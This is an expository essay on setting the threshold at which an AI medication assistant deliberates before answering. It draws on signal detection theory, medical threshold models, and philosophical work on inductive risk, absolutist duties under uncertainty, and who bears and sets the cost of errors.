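Few people can put a dollar value on not being medicated against their will, and many would refuse to try. A designer can instead ask how many needless deliberations they would accept to avert one harm. Respondents need to know what they are trading, so the designer might ask whether they would make 100 people wait half a minute, ask 20 of them an unnecessary question and give 2 of them worse advice to stop one son from hiding tablets in his mother's food. If they agree, the designer raises the numbers until they refuse. Some respondents should start from a high number and work down, because the first figure people hear tends to influence their answer.

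Suppose the answers settle at a ratio of around 1,000 for an averted harm. Deliberation averts the harm in only half of all target cases, so the ratio for a missed case is 500, which agrees with the prices above. A designer who forgot this step would use twice the ratio the respondents intended, and the system would deliberate too readily.

The ratio depends on who answers the questions. Kaivanto and Steel describe how Lusted, in 1971, arrived at a ratio of 400 to 1 for diagnosing tuberculosis by asking physicians about the value of correct diagnoses and the cost of errors. The questions covered the value to the patient and to society, but also the physician's self-esteem, reputation and professional fee, so a ratio obtained this way partly reflects what is good for physicians.

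The best-known ratio of this kind comes from criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin later raised the number to a hundred, and neither man calculated his figure. In a criminal trial, the false positive, a wrongful conviction, is the more serious error, but for a deliberation trigger a miss is usually more serious.

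Blackstone's ratio can also be read as either a price or a target, and the two are easy to confuse. As a price, it means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. As a target, it would mean that courts should free ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict, and a court could meet that target by freeing more guilty people without sparing anyone innocent. The running example has a similar pair of figures, a price of 500 and the roughly 400 false alarms that the trigger raises per missed case at the middle setting. The second figure results from the setting and the base rate, and comparing it with the price would be a mistake.

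The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compared the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed danger to explain why natural selection has left people so easily frightened. He called this the *smoke-detector principle*, because people put up with a detector that goes off for burnt toast if it also goes off for every real fire. In his example, someone at a watering hole hears a noise that might come from a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 100,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above about 1 in 1,000, and at that chance 999 of every 1,000 escapes are needless. Most noises that make someone run will signal a higher chance of a lion, so a smaller share of all escapes is needless. A well-set threshold can therefore produce many false alarms, but having many doesn't show that a particular trigger is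 well set, because a badly designed one can produce them too. The argument also assumes that false alarms don't weaken later responses, which may not be true of human reviewers.

A designer who already has a threshold can work out how much worse a missed case would have to be than a false alarm to justify it. In the running example, moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 130 false alarms for each extra target case caught, and moving from the middle to the loose one adds about 2,000. Choosing the middle setting from these three makes sense only if missing a target case is between about 130 and 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the people responsible find that range absurd, they should change the setting.

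### Whether people think harder when more is at stake

All these methods assume that higher stakes justify more deliberation. Levine and colleagues propose that people follow this rule when they make moral judgments. According to their theory, resource-rational contractualism, the ideal way to judge an action is to work out what everyone affected would agree to. Because this takes effort, people often use easier methods, such as following a general rule, and switch to more demanding ones when the benefit justifies the effort.

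Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested the idea on 200 people with two scenarios. In one, a doctor faces a queue of ten patients, and the first in line is never the sickest. Half of those who judged this scenario read about mild to moderate symptoms, and the other half about moderate to severe symptoms. The gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both versions. When the symptoms were worse, the acceptability of treating the first patient first fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and that of treating someone else first rose from 4.2 to 5.4. In the other scenario, a stranger offers a man money to paint his neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. People rated accepting the offer as more acceptable at $5 million (5.3) than at $50,000 (4.4).

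These results fit the theory, but the experiment did not measure effort. Wu and colleagues inferred from people's answers that they had used a more demanding method, but the answers could have changed for another reason. With $5 million, a man can compensate his neighbours far more generously, so someone who thought equally hard about both offers might still accept only the larger one. Wu and colleagues suggest that future studies measure or limit the time people spend thinking, which would give better evidence. Higher stakes also may not always lead to more calculation. In life-and-death dilemmas, people often keep to a rule, perhaps because doing so makes them look trustworthy.

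The experiment also included three language models from 2023. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction as people's in the queue scenario, but when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the first patient in line. The stakes had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's ratings, and affected Mixtral 8x7B's significantly only for accepting the stranger's money. We can infer little about current models from such old ones. Still, a designer should not rely on a model to adjust its effort to the stakes unprompted, and can build the stakes into the trigger instead.

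### Why the standard of evidence depends on values

Whether a case is a target case is a factual question, but values may still affect how much evidence a trigger should require. Philosophers of science have debated this role for values under the name *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and how much evidence they need depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, which Kaivanto and Steel retell, people should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

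Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. A trigger could sensibly be built this way, with engineers estimating the probability that a case is a target case and someone else setting the threshold. But the engineers' work would still involve some value judgments. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also make value judgments while producing the evidence, for instance when they decide whether to record a borderline tissue sample as malignant. People who label cases for a trigger likewise apply their own thresholds, and a trigger trained on labels from people who fear missed cases will learn to give higher probabilities.

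Rudner and Douglas left open how much values should change the threshold. Kaivanto and Steel use signal detection theory to answer this. They show that the best threshold depends on the base rate, on how well the score separates the two kinds of case, on how much worse a false alarm is than a correct pass, and on how much worse a missed case is than a hit. Values enter through the last two, which together give the cost ratio, while the first two are matters of fact. Because the last two compare outcomes, they include the benefits of correct decisions as well as the harms of wrong ones. Douglas's account mentions only the harms, and Kaivanto and Steel think this leaves out something essential, since the harm of a missed diagnosis is often a lost chance of treatment.

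Kaivanto and Steel also apply the theory in reverse to the convention that a scientific result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. For a test with a d′ of 2, this convention is optimal only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by how many times worse a false positive is than a miss, equal 3.63. If true and false hypotheses are equally common, accepting a false one must therefore be 3.63 times as bad as overlooking a true one. If false hypotheses outnumber true ones by ten to one, overlooking a true one must be nearly three times as bad as accepting a false one. Researchers who use the 5 percent rule may never have held either view. Kaivanto and Steel claim only that these values would justify the rule. A trigger's default threshold implies values in the same sense, even if an engineer picked it for convenience.

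### Wrongs that may never be traded

So far we have assumed that enough needless deliberations can outweigh one missed case. Under some moral theories, this is false for certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, which are always wrong whatever good they would do. If helping someone medicate a competent adult against her will is also absolutely wrong, then giving it any finite weight seems to be a mistake, and the system seems to have to deliberate even when the probability of it is tiny.

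Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examines three ways to apply an absolute duty when it is uncertain whether an act would break it. The strictest forbids any act with any chance of breaking the duty, which rules out almost everything people do. The medication assistant would have to deliberate about every message, since even a question about whether tablets go with food might come from a son whose mother has refused them. Some chance of error would remain even after deliberation, so the assistant could never answer. The most lenient approach applies the duty only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the duty would have no practical effect.

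The third approach is a probability cut-off, such as forbidding any act with more than a 10 percent chance of breaking the duty. The choice of 10 percent over 9 or 11 looks arbitrary, and Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a further objection. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. The moral theory requires killing a skier who intends to kill and absolutely forbids killing one who does not know what he is doing, but the marksman cannot tell which kind either skier is. Suppose each skier has an independent 8 percent chance of being innocent. That is below the cut-off, so the marksman may shoot the first skier and may also shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4 percent, so shooting both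 is forbidden.

Judging each shot separately doesn't solve the problem if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that this single act has a 15.4 percent chance of killing someone innocent, so the theory would forbid it but permit killing the same two skiers with two bullets.

The problem is much larger for a deliberation trigger because it makes so many decisions. Suppose the cut-off is a 0.1 percent chance of a violation, and the trigger lets 1,000 messages through without deliberation, each with an independent 0.09 percent chance of leading to one. Each decision is permissible on its own, but the chance of at least one violation is 59 percent. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted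 level, they would almost certainly punish some innocent people over millions of trials.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the duty is owed to each person individually, so the cut-off should apply to the risk each person faces. Each skier has only an 8 percent chance of being innocent and killed by the marksman, so the marksman may shoot both, with any number of bullets. This reasoning fits the trigger well because the 1,000 messages may concern 1,000 different mothers, each of whom can object to the 0.09 percent risk that the assistant takes with her.

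Huemer has two objections to this reply. One is that several small risks can fall on the same person. If a son asks about 20 different medicines, and there is an independent 0.09 percent chance that his mother has refused each one, her total risk is 1.8 percent, well above the cut-off. A trigger that scores each message separately would miss this. The other objection is that a limit on individual risk does not account for the number of people at risk. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war with any of three tactics, each of which would kill far fewer people than it saved. The permitted risk to an innocent person is 10 percent.

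| Tactic | Chance that innocent people die | Expected innocent deaths | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% that one dies | 0.1 | No |
| Bomb a building holding 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% that 500 die | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million civilians in each | 100% that a million die | 1,000,000 | Yes |

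The rule forbids the least destructive tactic and permits the most destructive one, because the random choice gives each civilian only a 10 percent chance of dying. A comparable trigger could save money by skipping deliberation for a randomly chosen group of users each day. Each user would face little added risk, but the total number of missed cases would rise. A limit on individual risk is therefore useful alongside a count of total harm, but a poor replacement for it.

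In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney argues that at least one cut-off is not arbitrary. He considers a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If there was no promise, going to the game is somewhat better than painting. When the chance of a promise is 50 percent or more, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so there is no good reason to choose the game. Below 50 percent, the game has a better chance of being at least moderately good, so this argument no longer rules it out.

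Tarsney treats 50 percent as a minimum requirement and accepts that it seems far too lax for serious duties, since a judge should not ignore a 49 percent chance that the defendant is innocent. A 50 percent threshold would be useless as a trigger for deliberation, because few messages are more likely than not to be target cases. He answers the skier example by treating the two deaths as two separate choices, even if the marksman uses one bullet. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he has one choice, and Tarsney's view then gives a different verdict on the same deaths, which he admits is counterintuitive.

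Another option is to keep the duty absolute when a violation is certain but allow small risks of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that cap the total value of ordinary benefits. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but a risk of up to 10 percent of killing one can be justified if enough lives are at stake. For the assistant, this would mean that no amount of time saved could justify knowingly helping the son to override his mother's refusal, but a small enough chance of doing so could be acceptable. The drawback is that once the total nears the cap, further benefits count for almost nothing, however many people receive them.

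Huemer prefers to give every duty a finite weight and multiply it by the probability of a violation, which is how the cost ratio works. People who reject finite weights can still require the assistant always to decline when deliberation establishes that the mother has refused the tablets, and use the ratio only to decide how hard the assistant should look for such refusals. A strict absolutist may object to knowingly building a system that will sometimes break the duty, but that objection also applies to a system that deliberates about every message, because it will still make some mistakes. People who object to any such ratio could instead set a ceiling on missed cases, although choosing the ceiling also involves deciding how many needless deliberations to accept.

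### Who bears the errors

In Nesse's example, the same person bears the effort of running away and the harm of meeting the lion, but the burdens of a deliberation trigger fall on different people. When the assistant deliberates, the developer pays for computation and the son loses half a minute. When it misses a case, most of the harm falls on his mother, who may never have used the assistant. The developer will hear complaints from users about slow or fussy answers but probably none from her, so a ratio based on complaints would be too low.

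A cost ratio also allows many small benefits to outweigh one serious harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about this among contractualists, who think that moral rules must be justifiable to each person affected. Some judge a rule by the prospects it gives each person in advance. On this view, people could accept quick answers with a small chance of serious error, because they regularly accept small risks of disaster for minor benefits, such as when they cycle to a shop instead of walking. Others judge a rule by what actually happens to people. They would ask how the designer could justify the rule to the mother who swallowed the tablets, when its benefit was to save 500 strangers half a minute each.

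The first view helps the designer less than it seems to, because the mother gets none of the time saved. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The assistant might meet this condition if quick answers generally help sons and daughters look after their parents better, but the designer would need evidence that they do.

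Errors can also affect some groups of users more than others. Kaivanto and Steel note that tuberculosis has been up to 17 times as common among prisoners in the United States as in the general population. They argue that testing prisoners with the general population's threshold can be interpreted as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

Suppose, in the running example, that target cases make up 0.5 percent of messages from people who care for a relative, ten times the overall rate, and that the trigger's scores are otherwise distributed as before. At the middle setting, the trigger misses 250 target cases in every million of these messages. The loose setting would miss only 50 but add 39,800 false alarms, or 199 needless deliberations for each extra case caught. If a missed case is as bad as 500 needless deliberations, the loose setting is clearly worthwhile for carers' messages, but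 not for messages in general, where it would add about 2,000 needless deliberations per extra case caught. A designer who keeps everyone at the middle setting acts as if a missed case among carers were less bad than 199 needless deliberations. But loosening the threshold for carers would also make the assistant interrupt and question them far more than other users, so they should have some say in the decision.

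### Who may set the ratio

The developer has the information needed to set the ratio, but also a financial interest in setting it low. Kaivanto and Steel raise the same issue in medicine, where a diagnostic threshold might reflect the costs to the patient, doctor, hospital, insurer or national health system. Users could reasonably choose how much delay they will accept when only their own interests are at stake, but the son should not be able to choose how much his mother's refusal counts.

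Philosophers disagree about whose attitude to risk should apply when one person takes risks on behalf of another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak argues for using the affected person's attitude if it is known, while Luc Bovens thinks the decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than that person. The assistant usually knows nothing about the mother's attitude, so Buchak's principle gives it little guidance in an individual case. A designer could at least ask people in the mother's position, such as older people who receive care at home, and include them, alongside carers and other users, on the panel that sets the ratio. The developer should publish the chosen ratio and the reasons for it so that outsiders can compare it with the ratio implied by the trigger's actual errors.

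Panel members can choose the same setting without agreeing on exactly how many needless deliberations they would accept to avoid one missed case. If one member would accept 200 and another 1,500, both should choose the middle of the three settings in the running example, because it is best for any number between about 130 and 2,000.

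## Computing the threshold

Once the designer has a price for each error, finding the threshold means comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a message is a target case and H the harm done if the fast process answers a target case. Let a be the share of target cases that deliberation corrects, and c the cost of one deliberation. Answering at once has an expected cost of pH. Deliberating costs c, plus the harm in the target cases that deliberation fails to correct, which is p(1 − a)H. Deliberating is cheaper when c is less than paH, so the rule is:

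deliberate when p > c ÷ (aH)

For the medication assistant, suppose that c is 1, H is 250 and a is 0.8, with one deliberation as the unit for c and H. A missed case is then as bad as 200 deliberations, the lower of the two figures the panel members gave. The threshold is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 250) = 0.005, so the assistant should deliberate whenever the chance that it is facing a target case is more than 1 in 200.

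If deliberation corrected only a tenth of target cases, the threshold would rise to 4 percent.

### From a probability to a score

A trigger often produces a raw score instead of a probability, and the designer then needs to know which score corresponds to 0.5 percent. That score depends on the base rate and on how well the scores separate the two kinds of case. In this example, target cases make up 1 in 1,000 messages and the trigger has a d′ of 2, which is well below the 3.97 assumed earlier but within the range of 1.4 to 4.7 found in the tests of crisis filters.

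Bayes' rule connects the two quantities most simply in terms of odds:

odds of a target case after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

A score's *likelihood ratio* is the height of the target cases' bell curve at that score, divided by the height of the ordinary cases' curve. Before the trigger scores a message, the odds that it is a target case are 1 to 999. To raise those odds to at least 1 to 199, which is a probability of 0.005, the score must be at least 999 ÷ 199, or about 5.02, times as likely to come from a target case as from an ordinary one.

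Swets and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox:

best likelihood ratio = (share of ordinary cases ÷ share of target cases) × (benefit of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of a hit + cost of a missed case)

In the example, the last fraction is 1 ÷ 199 rather than 1 ÷ 200 because a hit also uses up one deliberation. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which the amount subtracted is larger. It assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected and treated one, 5 to an unneeded intervention, and 0 to correctly leaving a healthy person alone. Missing the disease therefore adds 95 − 15 = 80 and intervening needlessly adds 5, so doctors should intervene when the probability of disease exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 5.9 percent.

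The last step turns the likelihood ratio into a score. If ordinary cases have an average score of 0, target cases have an average of d′, and both curves are normal with a standard deviation of 1, then:

threshold score = ln(likelihood ratio) ÷ d′ + d′ ÷ 2

For the medication assistant, this is 1.613 ÷ 2 + 1, or 1.81. If the curves had different widths or shapes, this last formula would change, but the designer would still look for scores with a likelihood ratio above 5.02.

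### Why a precision of 1.6 percent is optimal here

At a threshold of 1.81, the trigger has a sensitivity of 57.7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent. If a million messages contain 1,000 target cases, the trigger catches about 577 of them and misses 423. It also raises about 35,400 false alarms, so only 1.6 percent of its flags are target cases. The next table compares this threshold with other settings. The net benefit is the harm that deliberation prevents (an average of 200 per hit) minus the cost of all the deliberations.

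| Threshold score | Hits | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deliberate on everything) | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 0.1% | −800,000 |
| 1.00 | 841 | 159 | 158,500 | 0.5% | 8,900 |
| 1.81 | 577 | 423 | 35,400 | 1.6% | 79,400 |
| 3.00 | 159 | 841 | 1,350 | 10.5% | 30,200 |

The strict threshold of 3 has more than six times the precision of the best threshold, 1.81, but less than half the net benefit. Raising the threshold from 1.81 to 3 removes about 34,400 deliberations, 418 of which were hits. Those hits prevented harm equivalent to the burden of about 83,600 deliberations, so removing all 34,400 lowers the net benefit even though only 1.2 percent of them did any good.

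Precision is a misleading guide to the threshold because it averages over all flagged messages, while the threshold depends on those that score just high enough to be flagged. Among messages that score just above 1.81, only 1 in 200 is a target case, and deliberating on 200 of them loses exactly as much as it gains. Messages with higher scores are more likely to be target cases and raise the average to 1.6 percent. Any well-set trigger with a threshold of 0.5 percent will therefore have a precision above 0.5 percent, by an amount that depends on the scores. This assumes that reviewers give the 36,000th flag the same attention as the first.

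The best threshold still misses 42 percent of target cases. No other threshold does better overall with these weights on missed cases and deliberations, so a designer who finds that miss rate unacceptable must either get a better score or count a missed case as worse than 200 deliberations.

### When the harm is ten times greater

Suppose H is 2,500, perhaps because the assistant mostly answers questions about heart drugs. The threshold falls to 0.05 percent, the likelihood ratio to about 0.5 and the score to 0.65. Sensitivity rises to about 91 percent and the false-alarm rate to about 26 percent. In a million messages, the trigger catches 911 target cases, misses 89 and raises about 257,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.35 percent.

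The threshold is now lower than the base rate of 0.1 percent, so without any score, the designer should have the assistant deliberate on every message. The trigger then serves to identify the messages that are safe enough to skip. Skipping them raises the net benefit from 1 million to almost 1.6 million.

A tenfold rise in the base rate would lower the threshold score by almost the same amount as a tenfold rise in harm. So a designer who sets a raw score for one group of users and applies it to another with a different base rate makes the same sort of mistake as one who misjudges the harm.

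### Thresholds that nobody recalculated

In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) complained that people in many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. His examples were HIV blood tests and the inspection of aircraft for dangerous flaws.

Manufacturers chose the thresholds of the early HIV tests, apparently without publishing their reasons. Swets and colleagues compare three tests evaluated in 1987. Two separated infected from uninfected blood equally well, but one caught 95 percent of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent, while the other caught 92 percent with a rate of 5 percent. It is hard to see why anyone would want both settings for the same purpose. The manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood.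 Laboratories kept those thresholds when they began to test people, who face a frightening wait for further tests after a false alarm.

The laboratories also used the same thresholds for very different populations. Estimated infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the two errors were equally bad, the best threshold would range from a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. The more sensitive test used a ratio of 0.4 for everyone. Among low-risk donors, that setting is optimal only if a missed infection is about 8,300 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be defensible because donated blood can infect the patient who receives it. At the methadone clinics, it is optimal only if a missed infection is about three times as bad as an unnecessary second test, which is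 much harder to defend.

Aircraft inspectors had no common threshold for reporting a crack. In the 1970s, the United States Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that uses induced electric currents. Each technician reported whether a crack was present. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent, because some cleared nearly every specimen and others condemned nearly every one. Average accuracy also differed greatly between bases, with areas under the ROC curve from about 0.55 to 0.95. If people rather than software decide which of an assistant's conversations need a closer look, and they are told to flag anything worrying, each of them will likewise set their own threshold.

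Swets and colleagues report that in the 1970s, weather forecasters for commercial clients were already using the formula for the best likelihood ratio.

### Holding the action at once

Besides answering or deliberating, the assistant can hold the action immediately, which here means withholding the instructions for crushing tablets and asking the son to speak to a pharmacist first. This makes sense if a target case is so likely that deliberating would add little.

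Let K be the cost of a needless hold and b the share of harmless cases that deliberation wrongly holds. If a hold prevents all the harm in a target case, the three options have these expected costs:

- answer at once: pH
- deliberate: c + p(1 − a)H + (1 − p)bK
- hold at once: (1 − p)K

Deliberating costs less than answering at once when p is above the lower bound, and less than holding at once when p is below the upper bound:

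lower bound = (c + bK) ÷ (aH + bK)

upper bound = ((1 − b)K − c) ÷ ((1 − b)K + (1 − a)H)

If b is zero, the lower bound reduces to the simple rule. If b is above zero, the designer must avoid counting the same harm twice, because the earlier price of $1 per false alarm already included 70 cents for overcautious answers. If the designer counts those answers as wrongful holds instead, b is 0.02, K is 35 and c falls to 0.30. The lower bound is then 1 ÷ 200.7, which is still 0.5 percent to the nearest tenth, and the upper bound is 34 ÷ 84.3, or 40 percent.

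The assistant's trigger rarely indicates a probability above 40 percent. That takes a score of about 4.26, which only 22 in a million messages reach, and 12 of those 22 are target cases. However, the bounds change a great deal depending on how bad a needless hold is.

| Cost of a needless hold (K) | Answer at once if p is below | Hold at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.50% | 40% |
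| 2,000 | 17% | 97.5% |

When holding a message does little harm, the assistant can hold any message that looks even slightly suspicious without deliberating. When a hold could do serious harm, as when a patient must not miss a dose, the assistant should usually answer at once, because deliberating would lead it to hold too many harmless messages.

The same two bounds have been standard in medicine for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. They derived a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor should do nothing, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. In *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (2009), Kohn derived each threshold by setting the expected losses of two strategies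 equal. His formulas are identical to the ones above once the terms are matched.

| Symbol | In medicine | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| H | Failing to treat an ill patient | Answering a target case at once |
| K | Treating a healthy person | Holding a harmless case |
| c | Cost of the test | Cost of deliberation |
| a | Sensitivity of the test | Share of target cases that deliberation corrects |
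| b | False-alarm rate of the test | Share of harmless cases that deliberation wrongly holds |

Deliberation corresponds to the medical test, and the trigger supplies what doctors call the pre-test probability. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that a test is most valuable when the doctor would otherwise be undecided about the patient. Without deliberation, answering and holding are equally good for the assistant at a probability of K ÷ (K + H), or 12.3 percent. At that probability, deliberation is worth p × (a − b) × H, or about 24, before subtracting its cost. If the cost were more than 24, the two bounds would cross and deliberation would never be worthwhile.

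Both formulas treat a and b as fixed, but deliberation can produce a degree of confidence as well as a verdict. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification makes the range for testing too narrow when a test gives graded results. A doctor should require a stronger result before treating a patient who was unlikely to be ill, so the best combination of sensitivity and false alarms changes with the pre-test probability. Suppose the assistant's deliberation also produced a graded score, with bell curves of equal width that match the values of a and b above. If the assistant required more evidence to hold less suspicious messages, the lower bound would fall from 0.5 percent to about 0.3 percent. The simple threshold is therefore slightly too strict for a designer who can use graded verdicts.

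Doctors may not follow these thresholds in practice. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) proposes a version that adds the regret a doctor expects to feel after failing to treat an ill patient or harming a healthy one. In this model, a doctor who decides purely by intuition never orders a test, because intuition treats each option as right or wrong and ignores the probability that a test would change. The model is meant to explain why doctors differ, and gives no reason to copy them. But it suggests that people who choose a trigger's threshold by feel may be reporting which error they would most regret.

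### Capping missed cases

If the panel sets a limit on missed cases instead of weighting them against false alarms, the designer chooses the threshold that meets the limit with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Swets and colleagues describe the reverse, in which the tester sets a tolerable false-alarm rate, such as 10 percent, and catches as many cases as possible within it.

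Suppose the panel decides that the medication assistant may miss at most 5 percent of target cases. The threshold score must then fall to 0.36, where the trigger flags about 36 percent of ordinary messages. Per million messages, it catches 950 target cases instead of 577 and raises about 361,000 false alarms instead of 35,400.

The cap still implies a tradeoff between missed cases and needless deliberations. At a score of 0.36 the likelihood ratio is 0.275, so the odds that a message only just flagged is a target case are about 1 to 3,600. Deliberating on such messages makes sense only if missing a case is at least as bad as about 3,600 needless deliberations, which is 18 times the number the panel member gave. The panel may decide on reflection that 3,600 is right, but it should see that number before it adopts the cap.

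The implied ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm can change even when nobody has changed their mind about either harm. If target cases became ten times as common, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 360. At the original frequency, a better trigger, with a d′ of 4, would bring the ratio to about 240 and flag only 0.9 percent of ordinary messages. A 5 percent cap on misses is therefore much more demanding for a weak trigger than for a strong one.

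Caps are riskiest when the buyer of a system specifies only the hit rate. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly did this. They also describe a luggage scanner for plastic explosives that the Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. It had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but bombs are so rare that officials could expect about 5 million false alarms for each bomb found.

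Outsiders can understand and enforce a cap on the miss rate more easily than a formula with four inputs. A regulator could reasonably require such a cap, provided that the developer also publishes the number of false alarms and the weight the cap implicitly gives a miss relative to a false alarm.

### Stakes that vary from case to case

If the designer can estimate the harm, H, for each message, the system should deliberate when p × a × H is greater than c. The threshold for p is then 5 percent for vitamins, where H is 25, and 0.05 percent for heart tablets, where H is 2,500. A message with a 1 percent chance of being a target case should go to deliberation if it concerns heart tablets but not if it concerns vitamins. With a single threshold of 0.5 percent, the system would deliberate unnecessarily on many vitamin questions and fail to deliberate on many heart tablet questions when it should.

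Doctors face the same variation. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on how ill the patient is, because withholding treatment from a severely ill patient does more harm. It also depends on how the doctor and patient weigh each risk, and can change as the patient gets better or worse. Researchers have repeatedly tried to measure this threshold but have not agreed on a method, so a designer cannot expect to borrow a settled procedure from medicine.

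The probability that a case is a target case and the harm involved may also rise together. *The threshold model revisited* separates the usual case, in which the value of each outcome is independent of the probability of disease, from cases in which they are linked. For the medication assistant, a message that mentions shouting and spat-out tablets is more likely to involve a refusal, and the refusal is probably more forceful. If the designer uses the average harm of all target cases, the rule will then set the value of deliberation too low for the most suspicious messages and too high for the least suspicious. The right quantity is the average harm among target cases with similar scores.

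### Limited capacity

The formula assumes that the developer can buy as much deliberation as it wants at a price of 1. Human reviewers, however, may have only a fixed number of hours. The best policy is then to rank messages by expected benefit, p × a × H, and work down the list until the hours run out. If some deliberations take longer than others, the ranking should use expected benefit per hour.

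Suppose reviewers can handle only 10,000 of every million messages, but the trigger would otherwise send them 36,000. If all messages have the same H and a, the threshold score rises to 2.34 and the threshold probability to 1.44 percent. The trigger then catches 367 target cases instead of 577. The last message reviewed has an expected benefit of 0.0144 × 200, or about 2.9, and reviewing it costs 1. The developer should therefore hire more reviewers if it can do so for less than 2.9 per extra review.

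The capacity should be an upper limit, not a quota. In a week with few suspicious messages, reviewers who must fill a quota will end up reading messages below the 0.5 percent threshold, where deliberation isn't worth the time it takes.

### Scores that are not true probabilities

The threshold formula needs calibrated probabilities. A trigger is *calibrated* if about 1 in 200 of the messages to which it gives a probability of 0.5 percent are target cases. Many models report scores between 0 and 1 that are not probabilities.

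Developers often train a trigger on equal numbers of target and ordinary cases because real target cases are rare, which makes the trigger's probabilities too high. They are based on even odds instead of the real odds of 1 to 999, so the trigger would output 83 percent for a message whose true probability is 0.5 percent. If the designer applied the 0.5 percent threshold to these uncorrected probabilities, the assistant would deliberate on about 95 percent of ordinary messages. To correct a probability, the designer converts it to odds and multiplies by the real odds of a target case divided by the odds in the training data.

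Correcting the probabilities this way leaves the ranking of messages unchanged, so it cannot improve d′ or the ROC curve. It only brings the predicted probabilities closer to the actual frequencies, so that the threshold takes effect at the probability the designer intended. The trigger needs to be accurate near 0.5 percent, and a good average calibration score over all messages doesn't establish that. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a message with a probability of 50 percent, but it is twice the threshold here.

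### Uncertain inputs

Nobody knows the true values of H and a, so the designer needs to know how much an error in them would matter. In the next table, the true harm from a missed case is 200, but the designer has set the threshold using a different figure.

| Assumed cost of a missed case | Threshold score | Net benefit per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.98 | 31,100 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 71,600 |
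| 200 (correct) | 1.81 | 79,400 |
| 400 | 1.46 | 68,200 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | −75,300 |

An error by a factor of two loses only 10 to 14 percent of the benefit, so it matters little whether the figure is 180 or 220. An error by a factor of ten is serious. If the designer overestimates the cost by that much, the deliberations cost more than the harm they prevent. If the designer assumes 200 when the true cost is 2,000, the assistant forgoes a benefit of about 447,000, which is a much larger loss in absolute terms.

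A designer who is unsure which of two estimates of H is right should average the harms, not the thresholds. If H is equally likely to be 250 or 2,500, the average is 1,375, which gives a threshold of 0.09 percent. Averaging the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.05 percent, would give 0.275 percent, about three times too high. Expected harm is proportional to H but the threshold is inversely proportional to it, so averaging thresholds gives too little weight to the possibility of great harm.

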